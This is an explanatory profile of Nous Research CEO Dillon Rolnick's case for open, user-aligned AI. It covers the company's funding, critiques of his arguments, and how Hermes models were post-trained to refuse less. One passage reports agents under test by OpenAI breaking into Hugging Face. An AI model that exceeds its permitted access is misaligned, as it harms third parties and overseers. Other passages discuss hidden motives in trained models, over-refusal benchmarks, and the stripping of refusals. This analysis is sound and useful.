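# Dillon Rolnick's case for open, user-aligned and decentralized AI

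## Dillon Rolnick, Nous Research and its funding

Dillon Rolnick is the chief executive of Nous Research, a company in Austin, Texas, that builds artificial intelligence models and software and publishes them for anyone to use. He argues that a few companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, should not decide which values AI systems act on or who gets to use them. He thinks open development is safer. Outsiders could inspect the models, each model would follow the person using it, and training would run on computers around the world instead of in a few large data centres.

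A language model produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights, set during training. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and post-train it again. A small group that cannot afford to pre-train a leading model can therefore still change the behaviour of one that a larger company has paid for. Nous began by doing this.

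Alignment means making an AI system act on intended values. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, and Rolnick disagrees with the large laboratories on this point. Nous wants user-aligned models, which follow their user's instructions and values before their developer's.

Rolnick's views matter mainly because many people use Nous's software. In February 2026 the company released Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a model of the user's choice carry out tasks. *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports that eight months later Nous counted more than 24 million clones, or downloaded copies of the code. The number of users must be smaller, since one person can clone the software many times and automated systems clone it too. Nous also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of the text that AI models process worldwide,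 but no single company can observe the total.

Outside figures support this. In *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, 茄子 (2026) cited data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Hermes Agent ranked first on OpenRouter on 9 May 2026, with 271 billion tokens (short chunks of text) in a day. The ranking excludes what people send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it shows a lead among independent tools rather than in AI use as a whole.

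### From volunteer group to company

Nous started in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter, according to co-founder Karan Malhotra in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025). The volunteers modified existing open-weight models, chiefly Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, and released the results under the name Hermes. They also developed YaRN, a method that lets a model handle longer texts with less computation, and researched how to train a single model on processors in different buildings. Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team, helped with the research on training.

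The group became a company in 2023. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) names Jeffrey Quesnelle, Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as founders, but not Rolnick. In April 2025 Nous still employed only about twenty people.

The founders knew the cryptocurrency business before cryptocurrency investors funded the company. Quesnelle had been lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company, according to 茄子, and before that worked on software for testing vehicle electronics. His website lists two studies of anonymity in the cryptocurrency Zcash alongside the papers on YaRN and distributed training. Malhotra described the founding team to Schwartz as "crypto native", but said they had hesitated to bring in a blockchain until their research on distributed training gave them a use for one.

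### Rolnick's roles

Rolnick first appears in the public record in May 2025, as a speaker for Nous at Accelerate, a conference for the Solana blockchain. On 4 March 2026, TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026) gave his title as chief operating officer. By 7 October 2026 he was chief executive, the title Dina uses when quoting him. No reliable public account covers his career before Nous.

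Quesnelle was chief executive before Rolnick. He was introduced with that title on two podcasts, the finance programme Raoul Pal the Journey Man and Intelligent Machines, whose network published a summary as TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*. He was no longer chief executive by 21 May 2026, when Practical AI's *Hermes Agent* (2026) billed him as co-founder and chief technology officer, the title he now uses himself. If TBPN Digest had Rolnick's title right in March, and if Rolnick succeeded Quesnelle directly, the handover can be dated only to the eleven weeks between the Digest's report and 21 May.

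When Rolnick spoke at Accelerate, someone else still ran the company he represented. The fundraising note of October 2026 is his only known statement as its head.

### What Rolnick has said in public

Three substantial statements carry Rolnick's name, and they differ a good deal in quality as evidence.

The Accelerate talk, "Distributed Intelligence: The Alignment Protocol", is the only one in which Rolnick sets out his argument about alignment at length. It is recorded in an unsigned summary, Solana Compass' *Ship or Die at Accelerate 2025* (2025), published on 23 May 2025. The summary mixes paraphrase with nine short quotations and gets several names wrong. Nous Research appears as "Nuke Research", Nous's training framework Atropos as "Tropos", and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as "hugging phase". All three errors sound like the right words, which suggests that the summary was based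 on an automatic transcript. If so, the ordinary sentences in the quotations are probably close to what Rolnick said. Names and figures need checking against another source, and the emphasis in the paraphrase may come from the person or program that wrote the summary.

In March 2026, the technology talk show TBPN interviewed Rolnick about the launch of Hermes Agent. TBPN Digest quotes him only briefly, in a summary that also judges the company's prospects, so a reader cannot always tell his opinion from the digest's. In the clearest quotation, Rolnick speaks as a typical customer and says he would spend "a couple bucks but maybe not like a $100 a day" on an AI agent. He also called the software "a gift to the community". The summary reports his remarks on cost, the hackathon Nous was running and learning from users, but none on whose values a model should follow.

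Rolnick's note on the fundraise, which Nous published on its website in October 2026, is the most reliable of the three as a record of his own words, because he wrote and signed it. It is also a company announcement, written to present an investment in a good light. On its *Nous Blog*, Nous Research introduces the note by saying that it raised the money "to create AI that serves the people".

Rolnick's colleagues have spoken publicly far more than he has. Besides the podcasts already mentioned, Quesnelle returned to Intelligent Machines to discuss the agent in TWiT's *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out*. Malhotra gave the main interview about the 2025 funding, and in August 2026 he argued for open-source AI on a podcast that Yang (2026) introduced to subscribers in *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*. These interviews are good evidence of the company's position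 but weaker evidence of what Rolnick himself believes, since people who run a company together can agree on the product and have different reasons for building it.

### The money

Nous has raised about $160 million. Its first outside money was a $5.2 million seed round (the earliest stage of investment in a start-up) in January 2024, according to CypherHunter's *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million*. The backers came from the cryptocurrency and AI industries. They included Balaji Srinivasan, a well-known advocate of cryptocurrency; Vipul Ved Prakash of the AI cloud company Together AI; and Alex Atallah, who runs OpenRouter, the marketplace whose ranking Hermes Agent later led.

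| Date | Amount | Main investors | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 | about $20 million in seed rounds | Distributed Global, North Island Ventures, Delphi | none |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm, almost alone | $1 billion, for a planned token |
| October 2026 | $90 million | Nvidia, Microsoft's fund M12, Samsung, Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator, Menlo Ventures | $1.5 billion, for the company |

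Paradigm, which provided nearly all of the second sum, is one of the largest investment firms specializing in cryptocurrency. It confirmed the amount to Schwartz, but the valuation came from a person who spoke anonymously. The Block reported the $1.5 billion figure in July 2026, when the round stood at $75 million or more, citing a TechCrunch report that relied on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal repeated the figure in October. Nous gave no valuation.

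The two valuations measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Nous grew by half in eighteen months. An ordinary valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and usually a vote. A token valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens the project plans to issue. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency, and its holder has a claim only on whatever the issuer attaches to it, such as payment for computing work or a say in how a network runs.

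Suppose Nous planned a billion tokens. At a token valuation of $1 billion, each would cost a dollar, and $50 million would buy 5% of the supply. That price would be little guide to the price of 5% of the company. The business could prosper while its token became worthless, or it could decide never to issue one. In April 2025, Nous had not yet settled whether to reward contributors with its own token or with Solana's existing currency. The Block was still calling the token "yet-to-launch" in July 2026. Schwartz does not report the terms of Paradigm's deal, which may have included shares as well as rights to tokens, so nobody can convert the token valuation into a company valuation using public information.

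Press reports have blurred the distinction. 茄子 treats the $1 billion as the value of the whole company after the investment and says it became a "unicorn" (a private company worth at least $1 billion) with that round. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) refers to the "crypto token valuation of the company", which combines the two ideas.

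The purpose of the money has changed too. In 2025 Nous presented itself to investors as a developer of distributed training. It planned to spend much of Paradigm's money on computing power and to run its training network, Psyche, on the Solana blockchain, which would coordinate and reward people who lent their machines. The money raised in October 2026 will go into Hermes for Businesses, a commercial version of the agent. Nous promises to let companies choose models by price and purpose, keep their use of AI private and own the knowledge they put into the system. Dina's report on the round mentions no spending on Psyche.

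"Somehow, $90 million is modest in modern fundraising," Rolnick wrote in his note, adding that Nous had always done more with less. He is right by the industry's standards. Dina mentions that Instinct, another maker of personal agents, raised $1 billion in the same year.

### Investors and the mission

Nous Research says on its website that powerful AI belongs "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few". Rolnick treats funding as a sign of who steers a laboratory, so it is fair to ask whether Nous's own investors fit that aim. According to Solana Compass's summary of his talk at Accelerate, he traced the origins of the leading laboratories through a small network of donors and founders, citing a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 as part of his evidence.

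Several of Nous's backers have a stake in the centralized industry Rolnick criticizes. Nvidia sells the chips that fill large data centres. Microsoft has been one of OpenAI's main backers for years, and Menlo Ventures has funded Anthropic. For firms like these, a small holding in Nous is a hedge, because they gain if open models win and lose little otherwise. None of this shows that they influence what Nous builds. Dina's report doesn't give individual stakes, board seats or voting rights, so the extent of their power is unknown.

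Nous has one strong answer, which is that Hermes Agent's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. No investor can recall copies that people already have or, in practice, downloaded model weights. If new owners took Nous in another direction, outside developers could carry on from the last open version.

The protection covers only past releases. Investors can still pressure a company over what it publishes next and which features it reserves for paying customers. Nous already sells a hosted version of the agent for $20 to $200 a month, and a business edition gives it more reason to withhold features from the open version. According to the company's blog, Rolnick's note is meant to explain why the work "stays open", but that stated intention does not bind a future board.

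Cryptocurrency funding could also concentrate power among investors. Malhotra argues that people will lend their idle computers in large numbers only if someone pays them, and he described the contribution to Schwartz "less as a donation but more as a transaction". On his view, a token would draw many owners into work that only rich companies can now afford. But investors who buy tokens before launch can end up with a large share of the supply, and of the votes if tokens carry them. Malhotra conceded that the field has "a lot of room for grift". How far a Nous token would spread power depends on how many tokens go to contributors, how many go to investors and what rights come with them. In April 2025, Nous had not decided whether to create a token.

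The move towards business customers also changes who the user is. A company that buys Hermes for Businesses will presumably choose the models and set the rules its employees work within, so an agent that follows its customer will follow the employer. Control would still be spread more widely than it is when a few laboratories set the terms for everyone, but thousands of firms would hold it, rather than the individual users for whom Nous says it first adapted Llama.

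## Rolnick's argument against alignment by a few laboratories

Rolnick gave his reasons for spreading control over AI in his talk at Accelerate in May 2025. He said that the people building ever more powerful systems had reached "a fork in the road", and that most could not see it. The talk combines definitions, a history of the field and an appeal to join Nous's training network. In Solana Compass's summary, the argument runs roughly as follows:

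1. People mean three things by alignment: preventing misuse, correcting bias, and making AI respect human life.
2. Preventing misuse does not justify central control, because information is not itself a hazard and restrictions block harmless requests along with harmful ones.
3. Correcting bias does not justify it either, because whoever controls what AI tells people can promote an agenda, and the agenda may change with the politics of the day.
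4. Making AI respect human life was the original aim, but people who feared failure at it went on to fund and found some of today's largest laboratories.
5. Those laboratories put power in the hands of a small group who trust only themselves with it, and whose product may leave most people without paid work.
6. The options are to stop developing AI, to carry on as now, or to develop it in the open.
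7. Open development lets anyone examine the models, and a network of scattered computers could match the laboratories' scale.

Therefore, developers should build AI in the open, with many people contributing.

Most of Rolnick's argument is criticism of the large laboratories, and a reader could accept all of it without agreeing that AI should be open and decentralized. Even if a few companies have too much power over AI, publishing the weights of a dangerous model may still be a mistake.

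### Misuse and releases that nobody can recall

Rolnick told the audience, "We don't think that information itself is a hazard." He also rejected the idea that "good guys should have less access to tools than bad guys". The first remark is about information and the second is about tools, and a language model is both. It can give the same instructions as a manual, but it can also answer questions about them, look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong. Siegel (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, wants more open AI. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, he nevertheless accepts this difference, granting the critics' point that a research paper only describes a capability, while released software is the capability.

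Nous Research had defended open models on similar grounds before Rolnick's talk. Its unsigned essay *Open Source AI Ethics*, written before the November 2024 US election, compares language models to celebrity cookbooks, which have not turned their readers into great chefs. The comparison is good, but it implies that what would-be attackers lack is skill. The danger then depends on whether a model can supply that skill, which a cookbook cannot.

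*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

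The trial's results are fairly consistent with the cookbook comparison, but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

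AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more practiced users could probably get better results. Together, the two studies suggest that AI already supplied much of the knowledge and that the remaining obstacle was handling cells and equipment. Nobody knows how long that obstacle will last. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

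Outdated evidence is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights because a trial like this one finds no significant danger. A year later, someone connects the model to software that guides laboratory work, and beginners start to succeed. A company that had kept the weights private could block the requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published them can do nothing about the copies. Nous's users are protected from a change of owners because published weights can't be withdrawn, but for the same reason a mistaken release can't be reversed.

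Nous Research replies that secrecy fails anyway because every company leaks. It cites a break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system, a data leak at Anthropic and the leak of a Mistral model, but these examples give limited support because only the last put a model into other people's hands. A stolen model may also stay with the thief for some time, while a published one is available to everyone on the first day. It is better to ask, as Siegel does, whether an open model adds meaningful risk beyond what people can already get. By that standard, a small open model that performs worse than several others adds almost no risk, but the first open model to give beginners real help with a weapon would add a lot.

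A developer can try to lower the risk before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This suits an open model better than training it to refuse, because users can undo refusals with a little post-training but must teach the model missing knowledge from scratch.

Rolnick's remark about good guys and bad guys is most convincing for cyberattacks. Network defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and they can often repair a flaw within days. If only attackers have capable models, defenders lose. In biology, equal access to the tools does not give both sides equal chances, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

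### Bias and changes of power

Rolnick's argument about bias is stronger. He warned that people who control what AI says can use it to promote their own views, and that users who agree with those views today may oppose the ones it promotes after a political change. Nous Research makes the same point by asking left-leaning readers to imagine Donald Trump in control of powerful AI, and right-leaning readers to imagine Kamala Harris deciding what counts as misinformation. The argument applies whatever the reader's politics. Closed models also change without notice. Siegel writes that if a model gives a different answer next year, its user cannot tell whether the world or the vendor has changed. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it.

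Open weights do not make a model neutral, though. Its developers chose the text it learned from and the answers to reward in post-training, and people who modify the model inherit many of those choices. Siegel points out that most of the companies now celebrated for openness withhold their training data and training code, so outsiders can measure a slant but will struggle to trace its cause. Rolnick's answer is to open up pre-training as well, through Psyche. Until that works at scale, most users of open models are choosing among the values of a few large developers, although they have more choice than customers of a closed service and more power to change the model they choose.

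Others also want users, organisations and communities to decide what AI should do, instead of a few laboratories. Envisioning's glossary entry *Decentralized Alignment* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with naming this line of research. A closed company could in principle offer this by letting customers set the values of the models they rent. Rolnick's case for publishing weights is strongest here, because the company could also withdraw the offer.

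### How the laboratories began

Rolnick told the audience that "the true history of alignment" was more interesting than the debates over misuse and bias. He credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But the word seems to have come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI alignment*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, credits him with the phrase "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky and his colleagues used Arbital to write up their own ideas, so there was no obvious reason to play down his part there. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the phrase to an essay Russell wrote in November 2014 and dates Yudkowsky's adoption of the term to 2015.

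Rolnick's mistake is common. In *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader credits the term to Yudkowsky or his circle, and the blogger agrees. Rolnick is closer to the truth about the origin of the idea than about the origin of the term. Yudkowsky was writing in 2001 about "Friendly AI", meaning advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an academic history, presents him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as prominent researchers of that decade.

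Open Philanthropy did recommend a grant to OpenAI, of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It is a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In return for the grant, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The disclosures on the grant page support Rolnick's picture of a small, connected group. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

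But the grant did not create OpenAI, which had existed since 2015 and had other large sources of money. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. Because the grant bought influence over an existing laboratory, it is weaker evidence than Anthropic is for Rolnick's claim that fear of AI produced the laboratories.

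His other figure, that Open Philanthropy supplies about 98% of effective altruist funding each year, is too high. Moore and Hoeijmakers, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, put the total for 2024 at about $1.2 billion and Open Philanthropy's part at about $650 million, or 54%. Together with GiveWell, the next largest organisation, it supplied about 80%, and Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* gives about the same combined share for 2025. A narrower definition of effective altruism would raise Open Philanthropy's share, and the transcript may have garbled the number. In either case, one funder dominates, as Rolnick says, but much less than his figure suggests. Only about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money in 2024 went to reducing global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI.

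Rolnick's history also omits that OpenAI began with an argument very close to his, which is awkward for his conclusion. When it launched in December 2015, its co-chair Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy "we want AI to be widespread", and the other co-chair, Sam Altman, promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI was founded to prevent a monopoly through openness, but it later kept its leading models to itself, and it is now one of the companies Rolnick accuses of concentrating power. That is a reason to want more than good intentions from Nous.

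Rolnick also objects to what the laboratories could do to work. He said that their leaders think their product could "render the concept of labor itself meaningless", and he finds a universal basic income an inadequate remedy. Open models would help with part of this, because no single company could charge everyone for access, but they would not replace the lost wages of a bookkeeper whose employer switches to a free model.

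### Whether openness makes AI respect human life

Rolnick said that "Skynet was a closed source company," repeating a line from Nous's essay almost word for word. Skynet is the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Its makers lose control of it, and publishing its code would not have given control back to them. Openness determines who can use an AI system, while alignment, in what Rolnick calls its original sense, concerns whether the system will do what any of its users intend.

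The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), when OpenAI launched. He imagines two developers, Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any race between equals. Dr. Good can win only if she is far enough ahead to have time for testing. If she publishes her work, she loses that lead, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander also thought it was premature to worry about which company or villain would "use" a superhuman AI, since nobody had shown that it would be usable at all. Open Philanthropy listed the essay among its sources when it explained its grant to OpenAI.

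The argument assumes, as Alexander acknowledged, that AI will jump from modest to superhuman ability very quickly and that powerful systems will be hard to control. He allowed that openness does prevent a monopoly if progress is slow and control is easy. AI has since advanced fast, but through a long series of models from competing companies rather than in one leap, which weakens the first assumption. The second is still disputed. In a recent interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed the worry that a model may seem helpful but have motives that training gave it without anyone intending them. Making the model's weights public would not remove such motives.

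Connor Leahy, a leading figure in open AI, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that worked in the open, and then moved to closed alignment research at a company called Conjecture. Clearer Thinking links the move to how quickly AI's capabilities were outpacing people's ability to control it.

Advocates of openness have as their best reply that hidden motives are easier to find when more people can look. Customers of a closed service see only the model's answers, while researchers who have the weights can measure what happens inside the model as it answers, alter parts of it and see what changes, or retrain it to bring out concealed behaviour. Siegel writes that "an explanation is not an audit", because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Nous Research argues that without weights, safety research proceeds at the discretion of two or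 three corporations.

The reply is partly right, but inspection helps only if researchers can interpret what they find. Siegel himself calls today's open models "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". Finding a fault also does less good when nobody can withdraw the faulty model. A law could keep the benefit of inspection and avoid the danger of public release by requiring laboratories to open their models to independent researchers. Rolnick's list of options, which runs from a halt through the present course to open development, includes neither this nor any other kind of public oversight. Nous's essay predicts that large companies will capture any regulator, which may explain the omission. Capture is a real risk, but it has to be weighed against the risk of an irreversible release.

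Closed development does not guarantee safety. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an incident that the evaluator METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). But publishing the agents' weights would not have made them easier to control.

Rolnick's concern for human life is also hard to reconcile with Nous's aim of user-aligned models. A model that puts its user's values first has to help a user who wants to kill someone, even though respect for human life requires it to refuse. Nous could train its models to follow the user except where lives are at stake, but it would then be setting a limit for everyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. With open weights, any user who disliked the limit could remove it.

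## How Hermes models and Hermes Agent are made to follow their users

A user-aligned model takes its values and personality from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and seldom refuses requests. Nous Research wants its models to refuse a few kinds of request, but far fewer than the large laboratories want theirs to. It announced Hermes 4 in 2025 as both "user-aligned" and "neutrally aligned", and its technical reports use the second phrase. Quesnelle told Intelligent Machines, in TWiT's paraphrase, that the end user should decide what the model values, rather than the company.

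Rolnick is not an author of the reports on Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, though the second thanks him for reviewing the manuscript.

### How Nous made Hermes 4

The approach dates from Hermes 3, which Nous made in 2024 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) states that the training examples strongly encourage the model to follow its system prompt and the user's instructions exactly. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang also deleted refusals from the examples. They believed guardrails belong in the software people build around a language model, because the model can do little by itself.

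*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version of this process. The team started from three models that other companies had pre-trained, which were the 405-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then assembled about five million examples of requests and answers, most of them newly written by other models.

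A program called DataForge produced much of the general material. It has a model turn a passage from the web into another kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article into a rap song. A model then writes a task about the result, such as analysing the song's rhetoric, and another model answers it. A judge model grades the answer for qualities such as coherence, relevance and style. If the answer fails, DataForge requests improvements until it passes, and discards the example if the attempts run out. The judge is never the model that wrote the answer, because models tend to favour their own writing.

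Nous used about a thousand automatic checks for tasks whose results can be verified. A model attempted a task several times, and only successful attempts entered the training set. One check covers more than 150 output formats and tests only whether the answer is in the format the user requested, not whether it is correct. Another tests whether the model follows instructions such as putting every third word in French.

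The last step is the training itself. For an example with a system prompt *s*, a request *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum:

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before it. The sum leaves out the tokens of the system prompt and the request, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to imitate users. When the answers in the examples vary with the system prompt, training can reduce the sum only by making the model's answers depend on the system prompt too. If the examples contain no refusals, training makes the model less likely to begin an answer with one.

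Teknium and colleagues describe no separate stage for teaching Hermes 4 to obey the system prompt, so the model must learn this from its training examples. These include a large part of the Hermes 3 dataset. That dataset had 390 million tokens and the Hermes 4 dataset has about 19 billion, so the reused examples make up at most about 2% of the total.

### Two users, one question

Suppose two people ask whether their city should close its centre to private cars. The first has a system prompt that asks for an adviser who prioritises clean air and street life and gives definite answers. The second wants one who prioritises small shops and freedom of movement. A user-aligned model would recommend the closure to the first person and advise the second against it, while a model trained to stay balanced on politics might give both the same list of pros and cons. Both people should still get the same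 facts, so if a trial closure elsewhere cleaned the air and cost shops money, the model should tell each of them about both effects.

Closed models would probably play either adviser on a subject this mild, but Nous sees a difference in requests that come closer to a developer's policies. In its own comparisons, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted plainly fictional role-play to say they were AI, while Hermes 4 stayed in character. When Nous added a system prompt against flattery, most models only became less polite, while Hermes 4 also changed the reasoning it wrote before answering. These are selected examples, and Nous doesn't report how often each behaviour occurred.

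Hermes models score lower than their rivals on IFEval, a standard test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Hermes 4's largest version followed 82% to 85% of the instructions, while the four rival open-weight models in the report followed 90% to 92%. Hermes 3 had also trailed Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 at every size. Hermes may adopt a character more readily than its rivals, but it is worse at following exact instructions, even though instruction-following is its selling point.

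A model that relies so heavily on its system prompt can also behave strangely without one. Nous Research reported that Hermes 3, given a blank system prompt and asked who it was, acted like a frightened person with amnesia. This was most common in the largest model. Nous invited users to explore the behavior, but it is also a reason to be careful about calling a model "neutral", because training still determines how the model behaves when the user gives no instructions.

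The person asking the question may not have written the system prompt. A company that builds a customer helpline on Hermes writes the prompt, and callers usually can't see it. If the prompt tells the model to talk people out of refunds, an obedient model will serve the company better than a model with firm habits of its own. Quesnelle replies that anyone can customize the model through system prompts, but that is true only for people who run Hermes themselves or use a service that lets them set the prompt. For everyone else, user alignment moves control from the developer to the business that deploys the model.

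### RefusalBench

Nous uses its own test, RefusalBench, to measure how rarely a model refuses requests. Teknium and colleagues identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model earns credit for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over five runs.

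| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning before it answers | open | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | closed | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, answering directly | open | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | closed | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | closed | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | closed | 15.4 |
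| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | 5.6 |

Nous's post-training clearly made the model less likely to refuse. Hermes 4 scored about twice as high as Meta's version of the same Llama model when it answered directly, and about 2.6 times as high when it reasoned first. The results also show that open models don't always refuse less than closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, scored lower than every closed model in the table, and the closed Grok 4 came close to Hermes.

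VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* reported the top score, but its headline exaggerated by describing the models as free of content restrictions. A score of 57.1 means that Hermes 4 earned credit on about 95 of the 166 prompts, and it probably refused most of the other 71.

Hermes 4.3, a later model with 36 billion parameters, did better still. Nous Research said it had the best RefusalBench result of any popular model, open or closed, at "being helpful and aligned to the user's values", though the score isn't in the text of the announcement. The test can't support that description, because the judge looks only for refusals, and a false or useless answer scores as well as a good one. As Teknium and colleagues describe it, the test also doesn't put the same question under different system prompts to see whether the answer changes to suit the user.

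RefusalBench also doesn't distinguish between requests that a model should answer and requests that it should refuse, apart from the three exceptions. *OR-Bench*, another test of excessive refusal, adds 600 toxic prompts to its 80,000 harmless ones so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, a separate test of biology prompts with the same name, argue that ranking models by refusal rate alone gives the wrong order. Their main measure is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing. On the biology test's results page, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

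The range partly supports Nous's case, because it shows that a model can refuse dangerous requests without frustrating ordinary users, so some of the refusals Nous complains about are needless. But it also means a developer could remove the needless refusals and keep the others, which Nous's scoring discourages in 29 of 32 categories. To its credit, Nous publishes the models' answers along with the scores, so anyone can check which requests Hermes agreed to.

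### What Hermes inherits

Every Hermes model described here started as a model from Meta, Alibaba or, for Hermes 4.3, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Some of the example answers in Hermes 4's post-training came from another company's model, DeepSeek-R1.

Nous's post-training made the smallest Hermes 4 much less likely to refuse but didn't add to its factual knowledge. On Nous's refusal test, it scored 74.3, while Alibaba's own version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 42.2. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Hermes scored 5.5% and Alibaba's version 5.6%. All four figures are for models that reason before answering. If ByteDance left a subject out of its pre-training text, a user's system prompt won't restore it.

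Even a Hermes model's willingness to answer seems to depend partly on its base model. The 70-billion-parameter Hermes built on Llama scored 59.5, about 15 points below the smaller Hermes built on Qwen, though both were trained on largely the same examples. The models also differ in size, and the smaller one had an extra stage of training to stop it reasoning for too long, so the base model may not explain the whole gap.

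Quesnelle told Intelligent Machines that Nous opens up more of the process by publishing its data and methods as well as its weights. For Hermes, that covers only the post-training, because Nous can't publish the private text that Meta and ByteDance used to train their base models. Nous intends its Psyche network to remove that limit, but for Hermes 4.3 it used the network only for post-training. Meanwhile, being able to change suppliers gives Nous some protection, as when it moved from Llama to Qwen and ByteDance's model, but it still needs somebody to keep publishing good base models.

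### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent gives users control through the software around a model rather than through the model's weights. An agent passes the user's goal to a model, carries out the action the model proposes, such as running a command or opening a web page, and sends the result back to the model. It repeats this until the task is finished. Nous Research's launch page, *The agent that grows with you*, describes a program that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The model can be a small one running on the same computer or a closed one from a company such as OpenAI.

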